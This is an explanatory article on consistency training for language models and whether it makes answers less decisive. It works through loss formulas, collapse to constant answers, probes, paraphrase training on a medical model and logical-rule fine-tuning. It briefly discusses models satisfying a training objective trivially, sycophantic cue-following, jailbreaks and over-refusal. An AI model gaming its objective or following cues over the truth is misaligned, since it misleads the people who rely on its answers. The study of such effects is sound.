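# Do language models become less decisive when trained to be consistent?

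## What is consistency training, and what would count as becoming less decisive?

Consistency training is a group of methods that adjust a language model so that its answers agree with one another. It compares the model's answers with each other, whereas most other training compares each answer with something outside the model, such as a reference text or a human rating. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital under one wording of a question and Sydney under another, the training penalises the mismatch, and nobody has to supply the correct answer.

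Training without labels avoids the expense of labelling, but a model could then pass many agreement checks by committing to little, because noncommittal answers are hard to contradict. It could give probabilities near one half, decline to answer, or write so vaguely that no two of its statements clash. Whether training has this effect is an empirical question, and some results suggest that it instead makes models more certain or leads them to give the same answer to everything.

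### What the training rewards

Researchers do not share a definition of consistency. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, found many narrow ones, some of which contradict each other. A broad definition covers the cases that matter here: consistency training is any training that rewards a model for giving answers that agree with, or logically fit, its own answers to related inputs or repeated samples. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the core of it as a quantity for training to reduce:

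$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\big[\,d\big(f(x,\tau_1),\, f(x,\tau_2)\big)\big]$$

Here x is a prompt, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of varying the prompt or of sampling an answer. The function f is whatever the researcher measures in the model (its words, probabilities or internal activity), and d measures how far apart the two results are. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true or how firmly the model gives it.

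One family of methods enforces logical rules between statements. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that LLaMa-2 70b broke such a rule by answering "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. For a model that gives probabilities, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) states the negation rule as F(P) + F(not P) = 1, where F(P) is the probability the model gives to statement P. Logic-regularized fine-tuning penalizes a model during training for breaking such a rule; *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) does this with pairs of contrasting assertions.

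Current models still make mistakes with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions before and after inserting "not" or similar words. Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the originally correct answers stayed the same after the change, such as "Madrid" for a question about what is not the capital of Spain. The models made this mistake more often when they were more confident in the original answer, so a model that holds its answers more firmly can be less logically consistent.

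Another family of methods trains a model to give the same answer when a prompt is reworded or a cue is added. A cue is text that points to an answer without giving a reason for it. For example, a user asks what 2 + 2 is and mentions liking answer A, which is 5. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) first record the model's response to the plain question, then train it to give the same response when the remark is present. They call this bias-augmented consistency training. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains for consistency across rewordings of the prompt, also without labelled answers.

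The remaining family of methods uses repeated samples. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a bridge opened, and it says 1932 seven times and 1934 three times. A method of this kind might train the model to answer 1932, which would strengthen an error if the bridge opened in 1934. Africa and Mani, who note that "consistency is not the same as correctness", tested a variant that draws three answers, keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average log-probability per word fragment, and fine-tunes the model on it.

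Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for much more training of this sort, and they use one scoring function for all these cases. It gives 0 when a set of answers satisfies the required relation and −1 when it does not. They concede that a model can get the top score trivially, by settling into "overly conservative behaviors" that avoid contradiction, and they recommend pairing the score with an ordinary objective that rewards helpful and specific answers.

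### Decisiveness and informativeness

Decisiveness is how far a single answer commits. A decisive answer has a probability far from one half, or comes without hedging, and is not a refusal. Informativeness is how much a set of answers differs from question to question in a way that tracks the truth. A model that says "yes" to everything is as decisive as possible but uninformative.

Weather forecasters have long distinguished between these two things. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast probabilities are, and resolution is how well the forecasts distinguish between different outcomes. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) extends these terms to other kinds of forecast. Sharpness can be computed from the forecasts alone, but computing resolution also requires knowing what happened.

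Calibration can't substitute for consistency or decisiveness. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls predictions calibrated on a set of events when the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. A forecaster can meet that standard by giving the long-run frequency of rain every day. The rain-forecasting paper *Radar Maxima* (2025) says such a base rate is perfectly calibrated but "lacks informativeness".

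Decisiveness on yes/no questions has three common measures. In what follows, p is the probability of "yes", and pᵢ is its value on question i of n.

The mean distance from one half is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

and runs from 0 to 0.5. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, use its mirror image for a single question, u = 1 − |2p − 1|, which equals 1 when a model's answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree.

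Entropy measures how evenly probability spreads over the possible answers:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a yes-or-no answer is 1 bit when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, about 0.72 bits at 0.8 and about 0.08 bits at 0.99. Unlike the distance from one half, entropy extends directly to questions with more than two answers.

The margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, ln P(yes) − ln P(no). Its sign shows which way the model leans, and its size shows how strongly. It is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1.4 at p = 0.8, and about 4.6 at p = 0.99. Yoon and colleagues compute the same kind of gap for answers several words long by adding up the log-probabilities of the pieces. The choice of measure matters near certainty. When p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, its distance from 0.5 barely changes, but the margin grows by about 50%.

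The value of p may come from a number written in the model's reply, the probability the model assigns to the first word of its reply, or the share of "yes" answers across repeated samples. These measures can disagree. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found that the first fragment of the reply pointed to a different answer from the full reply on up to a fifth of prompts. Repeated sampling can also miss a minority answer. Huang and Zhang drew 21 answers to each of their moral questions, and they note that even when all 21 are identical, a minority answer could still have a probability of up to 13%.

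Written answers need a different measure. Older work checked whether an answer contained a hedging phrase such as "I think". *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) replaced that check with a graded score. A second language model reads the answer and estimates, from the wording alone, how probable a reader would think the claim. Refusals are excluded because they contain no claim to score. In the paper's tests, refusals made up 1% of replies to a plain prompt and 10% when the prompt asked the model to express uncertainty. The average score can therefore stay the same even as the model refuses more often.

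Refusals need to be counted separately. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to label each response to a harmful request as refused or complied. But refusing a harmful request, such as one for help with a weapon, is usually what the developer wanted. Over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines, is therefore a better measure of lost decisiveness.

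### Four models and ten questions

In an invented example of the loophole, four models answer ten yes/no questions, five of which have the true answer "yes". The first model gives "yes" a probability p of 0.8 when that is right and 0.2 when it is wrong. The second always gives 0.5, the third always says "yes" with certainty, and the fourth always refuses. A model passes the rewording check if it gives the same probability for two wordings of a question, and the negation check if its probabilities for a question and its negation add up to 1. Variation is the standard deviation of p across the ten questions.

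| Model | Rewording check | Negation check | Mean distance from one half | Variation across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or 0.2, in the right direction | passes | passes (0.8 + 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Always 0.5 | passes | passes (0.5 + 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Always "yes" | passes | fails (1 + 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always refuses | no contradiction | no contradiction | no value | no value |

The always-0.5 model gets full marks on both checks, just like the useful model above it. It is also perfectly calibrated, since it predicts 0.5 for all ten answers and five of them are true. The always-"yes" model passes the rewording check but fails the negation check. The refusing model never contradicts itself, so it passes the rewording check if the scorer counts refusals as answers, but if the scorer drops refusals, there is nothing left to score.

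The Brier score separates the models by comparing their probabilities with the truth. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The first model scores 0.04, the always-0.5 model 0.25 and the always-"yes" model 0.5. The variation in the last column of the table is a weaker test because it does not use the truth. A model that gave 0.2 to every true answer and 0.8 to every false one would have the same variation as the first model and would also pass both consistency checks. Measuring informativeness requires a comparison that uses the truth, such as the average p on the true questions minus the average on the false ones. That difference is 0.6 for the first model, −0.6 for the inverted model, and 0 for the two models that give every question the same value.

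This assumes that the checks compare probabilities. If they compare sampled answers instead, the always-0.5 model does badly, because it picks at random for each wording and its two answers match only half the time. The first model's answers match on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), and the always-"yes" model's match on all of them. So checks on sampled answers penalise indecision, while checks on probabilities don't. The flip rate, which is the share of questions whose answer changes when someone rewords the question, also penalises indecision, so a model can lower it by becoming more certain without knowing more. Huang and Zhang found something similar when they challenged models' answers instead of rewording the questions. A mildly worded opposing opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often when a model's own samples had been divided than when they had all agreed.

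### Flatter, constant or sharper

Evidence about training has to distinguish three outcomes. One is that answers become flatter: probabilities move towards one half, which lowers their mean distance from it and raises the entropy. This need not destroy information. If the first model in the table moved from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, it would still rank every true answer above every false one.

Consistency training has collapsed if the model ends up giving the same answer to every question. A collapsed model can be decisive (always "yes") or indecisive (always 0.5), but its answers are no longer informative. A weaker bias towards one answer can be mistaken for success. Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to give the letter that a cue suggests no more often with the cue than without it. The trained model answered "D" on 54% of multiple-choice questions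 that had no cue. A model that answers "D" regardless of the cue will seem to resist cues towards A, B or C. When Gupta and colleagues used a measure that corrects for this, their method removed only 18% of the harmful influence of cues placed just after the answer options, compared with 36% for bias-augmented consistency training.

A fixed lean towards "yes" is easier to detect. Huang and Zhang ask both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, add the two probabilities of "yes", and subtract 1. A model that always answers "yes" would score 1. The current frontier models they tested on moral questions scored within 6.6 percentage points of zero before any pushback. But a model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 would also score zero, so this measure cannot detect flat answers.

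Answers become sharper when probabilities move away from one half while still differing between questions. Whether gaining or losing confidence is an improvement depends on how often the model is right. Pres and colleagues cite research finding that language models are systematically overconfident, and some of it finds that reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. Suppose a model picks the right side on eight questions out of ten but gives its choice 95% every time. If training lowered that to 80%, the model's mean distance from one half would drop from 0.45 to 0.3, which looks like lost decisiveness, but its Brier score would improve from about 0.18 to 0.16. The first model in the table was right on all ten questions at 80%, so it would improve by becoming more confident. Moving to 95% would cut its Brier score from 0.04 to 0.0025.

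## What happens when a model is trained on consistency alone?

A model can reduce a consistency loss to zero while ignoring the questions. If it gives "yes" the same probability every time, a penalty for disagreement between different wordings of a question is zero, whatever that probability is. A penalty that requires the probabilities of "yes" for a question and its negation to sum to 1 is zero only if the constant probability is 0.5.

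A model can satisfy even the negation rule with confident answers that don't depend on what is true. It could assign probability 1 to every plain statement and 0 to every statement containing "not", and each pair would add up to 1. A consistency loss alone therefore permits models that are always confident and models that never are, and only experiments can show which kind training produces.

### A confidence term to rule out 0.5

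The 0.5 solution shaped contrast-consistent search, an early and influential method for extracting the knowledge stored in a model without using labelled answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method trains a probe, a small classifier that converts the language model's internal activity into a probability, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

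For each yes/no question, the researchers write one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and run both through the model. From the resulting activity the probe computes p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" text is true. Training minimises the average of this loss over all questions:

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

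The first term is the negation rule. The second is the confidence term, which is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

| p⁺ and p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows all score zero on the consistency term. The confidence term favours (1, 0) among them, and it penalises 0.5 more than any other answer that obeys the negation rule. The confidence term would not work by itself either, because it gives no penalty to (0, 0), where the probe classifies both texts as false.

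A probe that outputs (1, 0) for every question still gets a perfect score on the loss, and it could do so just by detecting which text ends in "Yes". Burns and colleagues prevent this with a step outside the loss. They subtract the average activity of all the "Yes" texts from the activity of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, which removes the constant difference between the two groups. This guard against constant answers is separate from the method's guard against flat answers.

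Across five models and ten datasets, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and similar probes trained on labelled answers reached 83.7%. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so training can't determine which end of the scale means "yes". The researchers used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which slightly inflates the 71.2% figure and means that no probe can score below 50%.

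The confidence term can make a probe confident without making it accurate. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, trained probes on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with an encoder that reads the question and a decoder that writes the answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the encoder probe gave more confident outputs, but its accuracy was 0.523, barely above chance. The decoder probe's outputs clustered around 0.5, yet its accuracy was 0.978.

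The decoder probe could be informative without being decisive because the prediction depends only on which of p⁺ and p⁻ is larger. A probe that outputs 0.51 and 0.49, in the right order, is as accurate as one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01. Fry and colleagues conclude that nobody should read these outputs as probabilities. The encoder probe was decisive but uninformative, even though the encoder's activity contained the relevant information. A probe trained on labels reached 0.888 on the same activity, and even randomly chosen probes averaged 0.60. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points to a likely cause. After the subtraction removes the "Yes"/"No" ending, the most prominent remaining difference between the texts may be something other than knowledge.

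### Collapse when the model itself changes

In *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) trained a whole language model, rather than a small probe, only on agreement between prompts. They used the 3-billion-parameter version of T0, an open model, and 11 datasets with between 4 and 15 prompts each. The loss pulls the model's answer under one prompt towards its answer to the same example under another. They point out that this loss is lowest when the model gives every example the same label.

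Training all of the model's weights on consistency alone lowered accuracy on all 11 datasets, and on almost all of them the model came to give nearly every example the same label. Its final accuracy was 50.0% on a task with two labels and 33.3% on two tasks with three, which looks like the result of a constant answer. On CB, which also has three labels, accuracy fell from 46.4% to 8.9%, which suggests that the model had settled on a label that was rarely correct.

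But in the same runs, training for agreement between prompts improved the model before making it worse. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model's score rose from 64.6% to 75.8% partway through training, then fell to 59.6% by the end. The problem became knowing when to stop without labels to check against.

Zhou and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between raters:

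$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

Here P̄ is the share of prompt pairs that agree, and P̄ₑ is the agreement expected if each prompt drew labels at random at their overall rates. Suppose the prompts agree 90% of the time and half of all answers are "yes". Chance agreement is then 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. If training raises agreement to 97% but also raises the share of "yes" answers to 98%, chance agreement rises to about 0.961 and kappa falls to about 0.23. The researchers kept the last copy of the model before kappa began to decline steadily.

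They combined this rule with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The combination beat the untrained model on 9 of the 11 datasets, by up to 10.6 percentage points. The largest gain was on RTE, but it probably overstates the method's benefit because the researchers had tuned their training settings on RTE's labelled examples. On WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to, the copy selected using kappa scored 58.3%, compared with 69.2% for the untrained model, although a copy from the middle of the run beat the untrained model. LoRA without the stopping rule still ended at 36.5% on WSC.

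Kappa is calculated from the labels a model picks, so it can detect a model that always gives the same answer, but not one that spreads its probability almost evenly across the labels. Two models that pick the same labels get the same kappa, even if one gives its preferred label 51% probability on every example and the other gives it 99%. Zhou and colleagues also identified collapse from the predicted labels, so their results don't show how confident the collapsed models were.

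### "Yes" to every X-ray

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports the same problem with a newer model and a different loss. The model was MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google that answers questions about images. In one case, it gave "yes" a probability of over 99.9% (a margin of 8.75) when asked "Is there pleural effusion?", but only about 35% (a margin of −0.625) when asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same X-ray.

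Their first attempt at a remedy used only a consistency loss, the symmetric Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answers to two wordings:

$$\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P_1 \,\|\, P_2) + D_{\text{KL}}(P_2 \,\|\, P_1)}{2}$$

P₁ and P₂ are the model's yes/no probabilities under the first and second wording. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so the researchers average both directions to treat the two wordings equally.

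After one pass through the training data (one epoch), the model answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. Accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%, the share of questions whose true answer was "yes". The model did almost perfectly on the measure it was trained on, because its margins hardly differed between wordings. The researchers had trained only LoRA weights, which again did not prevent collapse.

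Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute this collapse to the model taking the easier of two ways to agree. It can learn to answer both wordings correctly or to give both the same arbitrary answer, and the second requires no understanding of the image. They call the collapse a fundamental limitation of self-consistency training without supervision. That seems slightly too strong, because several of the T0 runs improved the model before making it worse. A safer reading is that nothing in the loss keeps a model at the point where it has improved.

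To solve this, they added an accuracy term, −ln p(correct answer) for each of the two wordings, which requires labels and has the same weight as the consistency term. They trained for three epochs on 500 pairs of questions with known answers, then tested on 158 other questions from the same collection, half of which had the true answer "yes". They also tested on 250 questions from PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection that they did not use in training.

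| Test set | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | Flip rate | 14.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mean margin difference between wordings | 1.63 | 0.33 |
| | Accuracy | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| PadChest | Flip rate | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| | Mean margin difference between wordings | 1.08 | 0.35 |
| | Accuracy | 66.4% | 69.4% |

On the first test set, the model flipped on 7 questions, down from 23. It got three fewer questions right, which could easily be chance. It answered "Yes" 76 times and "No" 82 times, so it was no longer giving every question the same answer.

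It is harder to tell whether the model became less decisive. The margin difference measures how far apart the margins are for two wordings, so halving every margin would halve the difference too. Sadanandan and Behzadan do not give the average margin before and after training, so some of the drop from 1.63 to 0.33 could come from margins shrinking overall. The fall in flips must have another cause, because shrinking all the margins by the same factor would not change any of their signs.

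### Why the penalty allows both 0.5 and "Yes"

For yes/no questions the symmetric KL penalty simplifies to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(p - q)\,(m_p - m_q)$$

where p and q are the probabilities of "yes" under the two wordings, and m_p and m_q are the corresponding margins. If p equals q, the penalty is zero, and it makes no difference whether both are 0.5, 0.99 or 0.01. The slope of the penalty is zero at all these points as well, so a model that has reached any of them gets no push to leave.

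Before the two wordings agree exactly, the penalty depends on where the margins lie, because a given gap in margins produces a smaller gap in probabilities near certainty than near 0.5. MedGemma's average gap before training was 1.63. With margins of +0.815 and −0.815, on either side of undecided, that gap gives a penalty of about 0.31. If both margins move up until they centre on 5, a "yes" at about 99%, the penalty falls to about 0.01, although the margins are as far apart as before. Leaning towards "yes" on everything can therefore cut the penalty roughly thirtyfold. Shrinking the margins towards zero would also lower the penalty, but this leads to flat answers.

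Training could have made MedGemma consistent in either way, and it led to a constant answer. This may be because a general lean towards one answer is simple to learn, but Sadanandan and Behzadan did not test this. They also do not report the probabilities behind the collapsed model's answers, so its constant "Yes" could look firm even if the model gave it a probability of only 60%.

The feared collapse to 0.5 and MedGemma's collapse to "Yes" come from different losses. A negation penalty rules out every constant answer except a probability of 0.5, while a rewording penalty allows any constant, and MedGemma's training contained only rewordings. Adding negated questions would have penalized always answering "Yes" and left 0.5 as the only constant solution. None of these studies trained a whole language model on a negation penalty alone, and work on logical rules usually adds labelled data,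 so researchers have designed against a collapse to 0.5 more than they have observed one.

### A check that a constant answer fails

Another way to avoid collapse is to change how consistency is checked. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's answer with its later verdict on that answer. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, then answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. If models were scored on how often they approve their own answers, a model that always replies "correct" would get 100%.

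Li and colleagues use randomness to remove this option. In some tasks they ask the model for either a right or a wrong answer, chosen at random, and its verdict on the answer has to match the request. In others the model has to pick its own answer from two answers shown in random order. A model that always gives the same verdict scores about 50%. Constant replies were still a problem in one task, which asked for harmless replies to harmful questions. The GPT models gave the same stock reply every time, so the researchers left them out of the results for that task.

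Each round of training collects the model's answers and verdicts, keeps the pairs that agree, and fine-tunes the model on those, without using labelled answers. On average across six tasks, three rounds raised the consistency of Alpaca-30B, an open model, from 65% to 94%, the quality score for its answers from 64% to 74%, and the accuracy of its verdicts from 80% to 88%. Agreement was a fair sign of correctness. On arithmetic, 83% of the answers that passed the filter were right, compared with 66% of all answers. Fine-tuning on unfiltered answers did not raise consistency.

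Training without labels therefore doesn't have to end in collapse, at least over a few rounds and when a constant answer would fail the check. But accuracy can still fall unnoticed. On a task that asked the model to change one number in an equation so that it came out to a given total, consistency held at 97% between the second and third rounds, while accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.5%. Li and colleagues measured accuracy, not probabilities, so their results don't show whether the model became more or less certain.

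### Anchor terms

The accuracy term in the MedGemma study is an anchor term, a second part of the objective that keeps a model from satisfying the consistency part trivially. Pres and colleagues recommend pairing consistency with such a term "to prevent trivial solutions". They describe three ways to combine an ordinary objective 𝓛, where higher is better, with their consistency score φ, which is 0 for consistent answers and −1 for inconsistent ones.

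A hard constraint maximises 𝓛 using only models that are fully consistent:

$$\max_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\varphi] = 0$$

An added penalty allows some inconsistency at a price, which the weight λ sets:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi]$$

Posterior regularization looks for the consistent set of answer probabilities q that is closest to the model's current ones, p, and moves the model towards it:

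$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \min_{q \in Q} D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

Q is the collection of all distributions that satisfy the rule. (The paper prints a plus sign before the last term, which would reward distance, but its description calls for a minus.)

In an appendix to an earlier version, Pres and colleagues discuss how to carry these out. Ordinary training methods generally can't impose a hard constraint, so developers have to enforce it when the model is in use, by discarding answers that break the rule. This leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, but users may get fewer answers. The added penalty suits reinforcement learning, with φ as the reward. For posterior regularization, developers usually sample answers, filter out the inconsistent ones and fine-tune on the rest. Pres and colleagues count the work of Li and colleagues as an example, though it has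 no separate 𝓛. Its protection came from the randomised check and from training on answers the model already gave.

Pres and colleagues report no experiments on trivial solutions. They mention one such solution, an overly conservative model, but their score would not lead to it on yes/no questions. The score applies to sampled answers, so it penalises indecision. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 averages −0.5, while one that says "yes" to every wording scores 0. This pushes the model towards certainty, as do rewards for agreeing with the majority of its own samples. A conservative model could score well only by refusing or by writing vaguely.

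The choice of 𝓛 also affects how decisive the model ends up. One option that Pres and colleagues suggest is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. This tends to preserve whatever confidence the model had, whether or not it was justified. An accuracy term like the one in the MedGemma study works differently. Take three models that all have a rewording penalty of zero, on a test where half the true answers are "yes":

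| Model | Average accuracy term, both wordings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 or 0.2, always in the right direction | 0.45 |
| Always 0.5 | 1.39 |
| Always 0.99 for "yes" | 4.62 |

The accuracy term penalises a model that always answers "yes" far more heavily than one that always answers 0.5. If a model can't tell the true statements from the false ones, it scores best on this term by giving every question the overall share of "yes" answers, which here is 0.5. If it can tell them apart, it scores better by committing to "yes" or "no". An anchor with labels can therefore make a model less decisive where it can't tell true from false and more decisive where it can. In early trials, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that giving the accuracy term more weight reduced the gain in consistency, while giving it less risked partial collapse.

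## What did adding logical rules to fine-tuning do to the answers?

A model either keeps a logical rule or breaks it, but training works in small steps and needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. One solution is to work out how likely the model would be to keep the rule if it picked each answer at random according to its own probabilities. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, took minus the logarithm of that probability and called it the semantic loss:

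$$L(\alpha, p) = -\ln \sum_{z \,\models\, \alpha}\;\prod_{i:\,z_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\,z_i = 0} (1 - p_i)$$

Here α is the rule, z is one way of labelling the statements true (1) or false (0), and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to statement i. The sum covers every labelling that satisfies the rule.

### Two ways to satisfy "if A then B"

Suppose A is "a daffodil is a flower" and B is "a daffodil is mortal". The rule "if A then B" allows three of the four possible labellings and forbids only "A true, B false". If the model gives the two statements probabilities a and b, the loss is

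$$-\ln\big[ab + (1-a)b + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = -\ln\big[1 - a(1-b)\big]$$

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the chance of breaking the rule is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the loss is −ln 0.37, or about 0.99. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the chance is 0.54 and the loss is about 0.78. The model can lower the loss by raising b or by lowering a.

| Starting point | Loss | After raising b by 0.2 | After lowering a by 0.2 |
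|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, b = 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| a = 0.6, b = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Raising b helps more in the first case, and lowering a helps more in the second. In general, lowering a helps more whenever a + b is less than 1.

Lowering a is the easy way to comply, because the model doesn't have to learn anything about B. If it denies that a daffodil is a flower, it satisfies every rule that begins with that statement. Once a reaches 0, the loss is zero whatever b is, so training no longer raises or lowers b.

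Neither change makes both statements settle at 0.5. When a and b are both 0.5, the loss is 0.29, and its slope pushes a down and b up equally hard. For a statement and its negation, a plain sum-to-1 penalty is zero when both are 0.5. The semantic loss for "exactly one of these is true" is 0.69 at those values, 0.39 at 0.8 and 0.2, and zero only at 1 and 0. It therefore favors certainty without the separate confidence term that Burns and colleagues had to add to their probe.

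Xu and colleagues wanted this effect when they trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, using labels for only 100 images and the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. The semantic loss pushed the classifier to commit to one digit on the unlabelled images too. Accuracy was 78.5% without the loss and 98.4% with it, compared with 96.3% when entropy was penalised directly. In theory, this kind of logical training should make answers firmer, but it doesn't guarantee they will be right.

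### LoCo-LMs

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari applied the semantic loss to a language model in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) and extended the work in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2025). They call the resulting models logically consistent language models, or LoCo-LMs.

Their data came from BeliefBank, a collection of simple statements such as "an albatross is a bird" (true) and "a computer is a bird" (false). They trained on 1,072 labelled facts about 7 entities and tested on 12,636 facts about 85 entities. BeliefBank also has 2,224 general rules, such as "if something is a bird, it can fly". Applying these to the training entities produced 14,005 specific rules.

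Calanzone and colleagues recognised that the rule alone could harm accuracy, since a model can satisfy it by labelling A false even when A is true, so they added the known facts to the rule. If A is true, the only acceptable labelling is "A true, B true", and the loss becomes −ln(ab). In the daffodil example, the starting values of 0.9 and 0.3 now give a loss of 1.31. Lowering a to 0.1 would raise the loss to 3.51, whereas under the rule alone the same change would have reduced the loss to 0.07.

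This removes the easy way to comply, but the training is no longer about consistency alone. When A is labelled true, the loss is the ordinary accuracy penalty on both statements, and the rule supplies the label for B. If A is false, the loss only teaches the model to reject A and teaches it nothing about B.

The first experiments used Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. They compared fine-tuning with logical rules to ordinary fine-tuning on labelled facts and to ConCoRD, an earlier method that leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate logic solver to revise its answers until they are consistent with each other. The factuality score is F1, which combines the share of the model's "true" answers that are right with the share of true facts it finds. The consistency score is the share of rules the model follows, counting only rules whose "if" part it calls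 true.

| Method | Labelled facts used in training | Factuality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Macaw | none | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ConCoRD | none | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | "if" parts only | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss | "if" parts only | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | random 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Semantic loss | random 10% | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | random 75% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
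| Semantic loss | random 75% | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Adding logical rules made the largest difference when the training labels covered only the rules' "if" parts. When the model was trained directly on most of the facts, the rules added nothing to consistency and slightly lowered factuality.

The model trained only on labels scored 0.03 because it came to call nearly every fact "false", and it did so without any consistency training. About 90% of the facts were false, so these answers would be right about 90% of the time, but F1 is zero for a model that never identifies a true fact. When a model can't tell true from false, the accuracy penalty pushes the probability it gives to "true" towards the overall share of true statements. With that share at about 10%, the model answers "false" every time.

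The researchers counted any reply in the wrong format as "false", so the scores don't distinguish a firm denial from a failure to answer. The experiment therefore does not show that the semantic loss makes models more willing to commit.

### Which answers did the larger models give?

Calanzone and colleagues then trained LLaMA-2-7B, a general-purpose open model from Meta, in three ways: on negations, on implications combined with known facts, and on both. They tested every model with four pairs of answer words, such as "yes" and "no" or "right" and "wrong", and averaged the results. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity rises when a model gives lower probability to the words in a text.

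| Model | Factuality | Negations kept | Implications kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, untrained | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 52.3 |
| Same, prompted to reason in steps | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 52.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, untrained | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 44.9 |
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 116.9 |
| 7B, negations | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 62.2 |
| 7B, implications and facts | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 67.2 |
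| 7B, both | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 62.2 |

The model trained on implications scored almost perfectly on facts and implications but was consistent on only 1% of negations. Its answers no longer depended on the word "not", so it would accept both that an albatross is a bird and that it isn't. It hadn't collapsed to one answer, since it could still tell true facts from false ones. Adding negations to the training fixed most of the negation errors but lowered factuality from 0.98 to 0.75.

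The results also depended heavily on the answer words, which the averages don't show. The model trained on negations kept all of them when it answered "yes" or "no", but none when it answered "right" or "wrong". The researchers had used only two pairs of answer words in training, which probably explains the difference.

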